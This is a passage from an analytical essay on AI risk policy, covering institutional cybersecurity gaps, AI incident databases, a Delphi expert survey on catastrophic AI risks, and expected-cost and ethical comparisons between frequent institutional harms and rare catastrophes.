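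Two months was not enough for many hospitals, because a hospital may have to take a scanner away from patients, whereas an office worker can restart a computer at lunchtime.

Hospitals may have improved since WannaCry, but the National Audit Office found in January 2025 that 58 critical government systems had significant security gaps, and that the government didn't know how vulnerable at least 228 older systems were. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's head as saying that organisations had tolerated weaknesses "for far too long". NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" and calls for urgent investment. These findings support the complaint that institutions neglect their systems, whether or not they use AI.

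Small organisations may also struggle to hire outside security help. Kobie reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (2026) that some security companies can't keep up with the rise in attacks, although not all agree that there is a shortage. A school with no security staff has few alternatives if these companies turn it away.

Institutions also need to move increasingly quickly. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC now advises organisations to expose less to the internet and install important updates within hours. A council that installs updates once a month would leave the average new flaw open for about two weeks, and some attackers need less than three hours.

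Institutions can adapt faster if fewer organisations do the work. If 5,000 schools use the same online records system, its supplier can fix a flaw once for all of them. This probably protects schools more than 5,000 separate training courses would. But sharing a system also makes its supplier a more valuable target. The FBI's November alert describes an attack on customers of the ConnectWise backup service that led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 other organisations. Central services therefore bring back some of the brittleness that Narayanan and Kapoor dislike in nonproliferation.

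AI can help defenders too, but they can't use it as freely as attackers can. A hospital whose defensive agent crashes a server may lose access to its patients' records, but an attacker whose agent crashes a target's server may just try another target. Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects this imbalance to increase attacks while automated defences catch up.

Hurried repairs can disrupt services. Johnson writes that recent outages in the United States appear to have resulted partly from organisations rushing to fix flaws that AI had found. An agency that installs every update immediately may bring down the service it is trying to protect, but waiting a month leaves it open to attack. Testing each update on a few machines first reduces the risk of an outage and leaves the agency exposed for only a few more hours, rather than weeks.

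The FBI recommends automatically cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, with staff reviewing the response afterwards, but it still wants people to approve payments (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). This division makes sense because an agency can usually reconnect a computer more easily than it can recover money. But a hospital might isolate the computer that shows nurses which drugs to give, so it would need to test automatic isolation on its own network and decide in advance which machines to exclude.

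## Weighing frequent harms against rare catastrophes

A hospital with a limited budget may have to choose between testing its diagnostic software and repairing its network. Governments make similar choices with much more money. To choose well, they would need to know how much harm comes from badly checked systems and how much could come from dangerous capabilities. The evidence is mainly records of past incidents and experts' guesses about future ones.

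### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced repository of media reports (Booth, 2026), covers events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to the AI Index from Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026).

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a separate monitor, which uses language models to sort news events into incidents, hazards that could plausibly lead to one, and unrelated stories. According to the legal technology company HaystackID, the monitor logged 435 reports in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. The monitor therefore logs almost as much in a month as the AI Incident Database does in a year.

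That difference comes largely from how the two databases were built. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that the OECD monitor tends to include composite stories alongside separate events, while the AI Incident Database sometimes puts several related events under one title. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the AI Incident Database had condensed 5,499 reports into 1,366 incidents by March 2026, or about four reports per incident.

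Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology use language models to classify the same incidents by type, severity and whether anyone intended the harm. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) lists the three most common types as discrimination and toxic content, malicious actors, and failures and limitations of AI systems. Misuse and malfunction are therefore both common in the record, but the categories don't exactly match the two sides of the dispute. Discrimination can come from a faulty hiring tool or from somebody who asks a working model for racist pictures. An AI-assisted attack on a school counts as misuse even if the school had ignored a free security update.

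Severity is harder to classify. When two reviewers independently rated ten incidents for the MIT project, their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents is a tiny sample, but totals based on severity ratings of news reports are likely to contain a lot of error.

### Why the counts can't settle the question

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) is probably right that such totals severely understate the harm, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires reports only of serious incidents. It also takes the rising totals as a sign that deployment is outpacing assurance, which doesn't follow. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, incidents per use fell by about 22%, even though the total rose by 55%.

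Totals also depend on what editors have time to enter. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, but some came from working through older stories, and the batch includes a concentrated set from Kosovo (Atherton, 2026). Figures for past years keep changing too, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a database of failures by AI agents, states that its data cannot support estimates of how common failures are or claims about whether autonomy or weak controls caused them.

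Even a complete list of incidents would measure harm poorly, because it could count Robodebt, a scheme that raised false debts against more than 400,000 people, and a single insulting chatbot reply as one incident each. It also couldn't include disasters that haven't happened. A disaster with a 2% chance each year has an 82% chance of not occurring over a decade, so ten years without one would tell us little about the risk. Blogger titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* adds that a trend line drawn through deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to the AI we already have.

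### What 272 experts expected

When a harm has no record, researchers can ask experts about it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three monthly rounds from September to November 2025. It included 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round.

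The experts considered 24 risks over the five years to 2030. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks ("business as usual"), and once assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, followed by the two that most resemble unchecked deployment.

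| Risk | Average severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 3.44 or less | At least 5% | 5–10% |
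| Overreliance and unsafe use | 3.44 or less | At least 5% | 5–10% |

The severity ranking supports people who worry about capabilities less than it seems to, because some of its categories include unchecked deployment and unintended errors. Dangerous capabilities and weapons are at the top, and overreliance came 20th. But "competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing to develop and deploy AI, and so releasing unsafe and error-prone systems. This is a kind of unchecked deployment, though by developers more than by courts or benefits agencies. "False information" includes errors that nobody intended, such as invented citations, and "dangerous capabilities" includes harm from a system that simply fails.

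The differences are also small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics. Mitigation cut the estimated chance of catastrophe by 58% for competitive dynamics and 44% for dangerous capabilities, which might mean hurried release is easier to fix. However, Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the mitigations vague, so each expert may have imagined different policies.

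### Who was on the panel

Saeri and colleagues recruited experts through conferences, publications, professional networks, referrals and a public self-nomination form. To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey. People worried about AI are more likely to study its risks and to answer a long questionnaire about them, so the panel may be more pessimistic than AI experts in general. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

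Experts also rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about. Of these experts, 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, 68 in competitive dynamics and 127 in lack of robustness. Some of the difference between two risks' ratings may therefore reflect who rated them. When all the experts chose up to three top concerns from the whole list, overreliance rose from 20th to eighth. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of the panel chose them.

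### Why 21.5% is not a death toll

The 21.5% chance of catastrophe covers harms that kill no one, so it can't be multiplied by a million deaths to get 215,000 expected deaths. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost at least $100 billion, or did intangible damage on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. An expert who expected a $100 billion loss and no deaths would have given the same answer as one who expected a terrible pandemic.

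Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presents the result as a 20% chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do enough damage to kill millions of people. The study doesn't support a figure for deaths on that scale. The 24 percentages also can't be added together, because one disaster could belong to several categories.

Frequent harms could also reach the threshold. One anonymous panellist thought it would be extremely difficult to keep the cost of biased AI decisions below $20 billion a year. At that rate, the cost would reach $100 billion in five years without any single catastrophe.

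### A break-even calculation

The same panellist thought that unintentional bias in recruitment, insurance and lending was sure to cost more than $2 billion a year. This is one person's guess, but it is a convenient figure for comparing all the failures of badly checked systems with a rare disaster. The two have the same expected cost when:

yearly chance of disaster = yearly cost of institutional failures / loss from the disaster

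For a disaster that costs $100 billion, this is 2 / 100, or 2% a year. The next table shows the disaster's expected yearly cost under other assumptions. Where that cost exceeds $2 billion, the disaster is the larger risk in expectation.

| Yearly chance | Loss of $10 billion | Loss of $100 billion | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | $2 million | $20 million | $200 million | $2 billion |
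| 0.2% | $20 million | $200 million | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| 2% | $200 million | $2 billion | $20 billion | $200 billion |
| 20% | $2 billion | $20 billion | $200 billion | $2 trillion |

If preventing one death is worth $10 million, which is close to the values US regulators use, a million deaths amount to a loss of $10 trillion. An attack on that scale would match the average annual harm from the institutional failures even if it happened only once in 5,000 years on average. A computer outage costing $10 billion would have to happen every five years to do the same. Two people's estimates of the loss from a "catastrophe" can therefore differ by a factor of a thousand before they discuss how likely it is.

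The cost of institutional failures is just as uncertain. If it is $20 billion a year, the break-even chance of a $100 billion disaster rises from 2% to 20%.

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe are too imprecise to show whether rare catastrophes outweigh frequent harms. Saeri and colleagues say that their panel's judgments broadly agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". If the panel's estimate for the $100 billion disaster were ten times too high, the expected cost would be $200 million rather than $2 billion. They also cite estimates from earlier forecasting tournaments, which range from 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe that kills around 800 million people by 2030. That range implies between 80,000 and 2.8 million expected deaths.

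The result also depends on how the estimates are averaged. If half of a panel says 4% a year and the other half says 0.04%, the ordinary average is about 2%, almost exactly the break-even point. The geometric average, which gives less weight to the highest estimates, is 0.4%, and the expected cost of the disaster falls to $400 million. Saeri and colleagues report ordinary averages, and their experts disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were.

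### Should anyone use these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that such probabilities have no solid basis is strongest for threats to humanity's survival. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that putting a number on such a threat makes speculation look like measurement.

A forecaster's track record is of limited help in judging their estimates of rare catastrophes. If a forecaster gives 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance each when the true chance is 0.01%, probably none will happen. But there would be a 37% chance of none happening even if the forecaster were right, so the result wouldn't reveal that the estimates were 100 times too high. A good record on elections, which happen often enough to reveal mistakes, doesn't show that the same person can tell a 1% chance from a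 0.01% chance.

In a comment on the essay at the website formerly called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander replies that uncertainty weakens both sides' claims. If nobody can estimate the risk, he argues, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary or would make the danger worse. But he readily accepts the essay's advice that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

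A government's choices can also imply a probability that nobody has estimated. If it declines to spend $200 million a year on a measure that would certainly prevent a $100 billion disaster, it is acting as if the chance of that disaster were below 0.2% a year. Officials may have other reasons for declining, such as doubts about whether the measure would work. But writing down the implied probability lets other people challenge an assumption that could otherwise affect budgets for years.

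Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes, and promotes ways to express uncertainty other than a single probability. A simple one is to ask how likely a disaster must be before a policy is worthwhile. A programme that costs $50 million a year and cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster by a tenth pays for itself if that chance is above 0.5% a year. Officials can go ahead without agreeing on a figure if credible estimates run from 1% to 5%, but if the range is 0.01% to 5%, they can't decide from this calculation alone, because some estimates fall below the threshold. But if the programme repairs hospital networks and prevents $60 million a year in losses from ordinary attacks, those savings alone exceed its cost.

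Another approach is to set a limit on each risk without ranking it against the others. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that most established frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Using a limit is sensible when every estimate is far above it, but officials need a rough probability to know whether that is the case. If several risks exceed the limit, they still have to decide what to fund first.

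### Certain harm to a few, possible harm to many

People can agree on every estimate and still disagree about which risk is greater. Losing $1,000 hurts a benefits claimant far more than it hurts a bank, so $2 billion in false debts does more damage than $2 billion in trading losses. That is a reason to count institutional failures for more than their dollar cost. Catastrophes may also deserve extra weight. Households pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back because one ruinous loss is harder to bear than many small ones, and a society may reasonably do the same to avoid a disaster from which it might not recover.

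A harder question is whether certain harm to particular people should count for more than a small chance of harm to many. A government might have enough money for only one of two programmes. The first would save 100 families from wrongful demands that are certain to ruin them. The second would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a cyberattack that would ruin two million families. The first would save 100 families from ruin, while the second would save 200 on average.

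The second programme prevents more expected harm, but someone who asks which person has the strongest complaint might choose the first, because each of the 100 families faces certain ruin while each of the two million faces a risk of 0.01%. But a government may face many such risks. If it ignored 10,000 independent risks of this size, it should expect about one of them to happen, and the two million ruined families would take little comfort from knowing that their own risk had been low.

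People also care more about victims they can identify. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the public will send money for a named child's operation but take little notice when deaths rise slightly because hospitals have got worse. We therefore sympathize strongly with the victims of past scandals, many of whom are still owed compensation. That sympathy is a weaker argument for putting software tests ahead of pandemic preparation, because before an agency switches on a new system, the people it will wrongly accuse are as anonymous as the victims of a future pandemic.

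Responsibility is a better reason to treat the two kinds of harm differently. A state that demands money from someone who owes nothing has wronged her, and it can't excuse itself by saying that it spent the software testing budget on vaccines. It owes her a correct decision regardless of how software errors rank among the world's dangers. A company that releases a model has a similar duty if it has good reason to think the model will help somebody make a weapon, even if an attack is unlikely.
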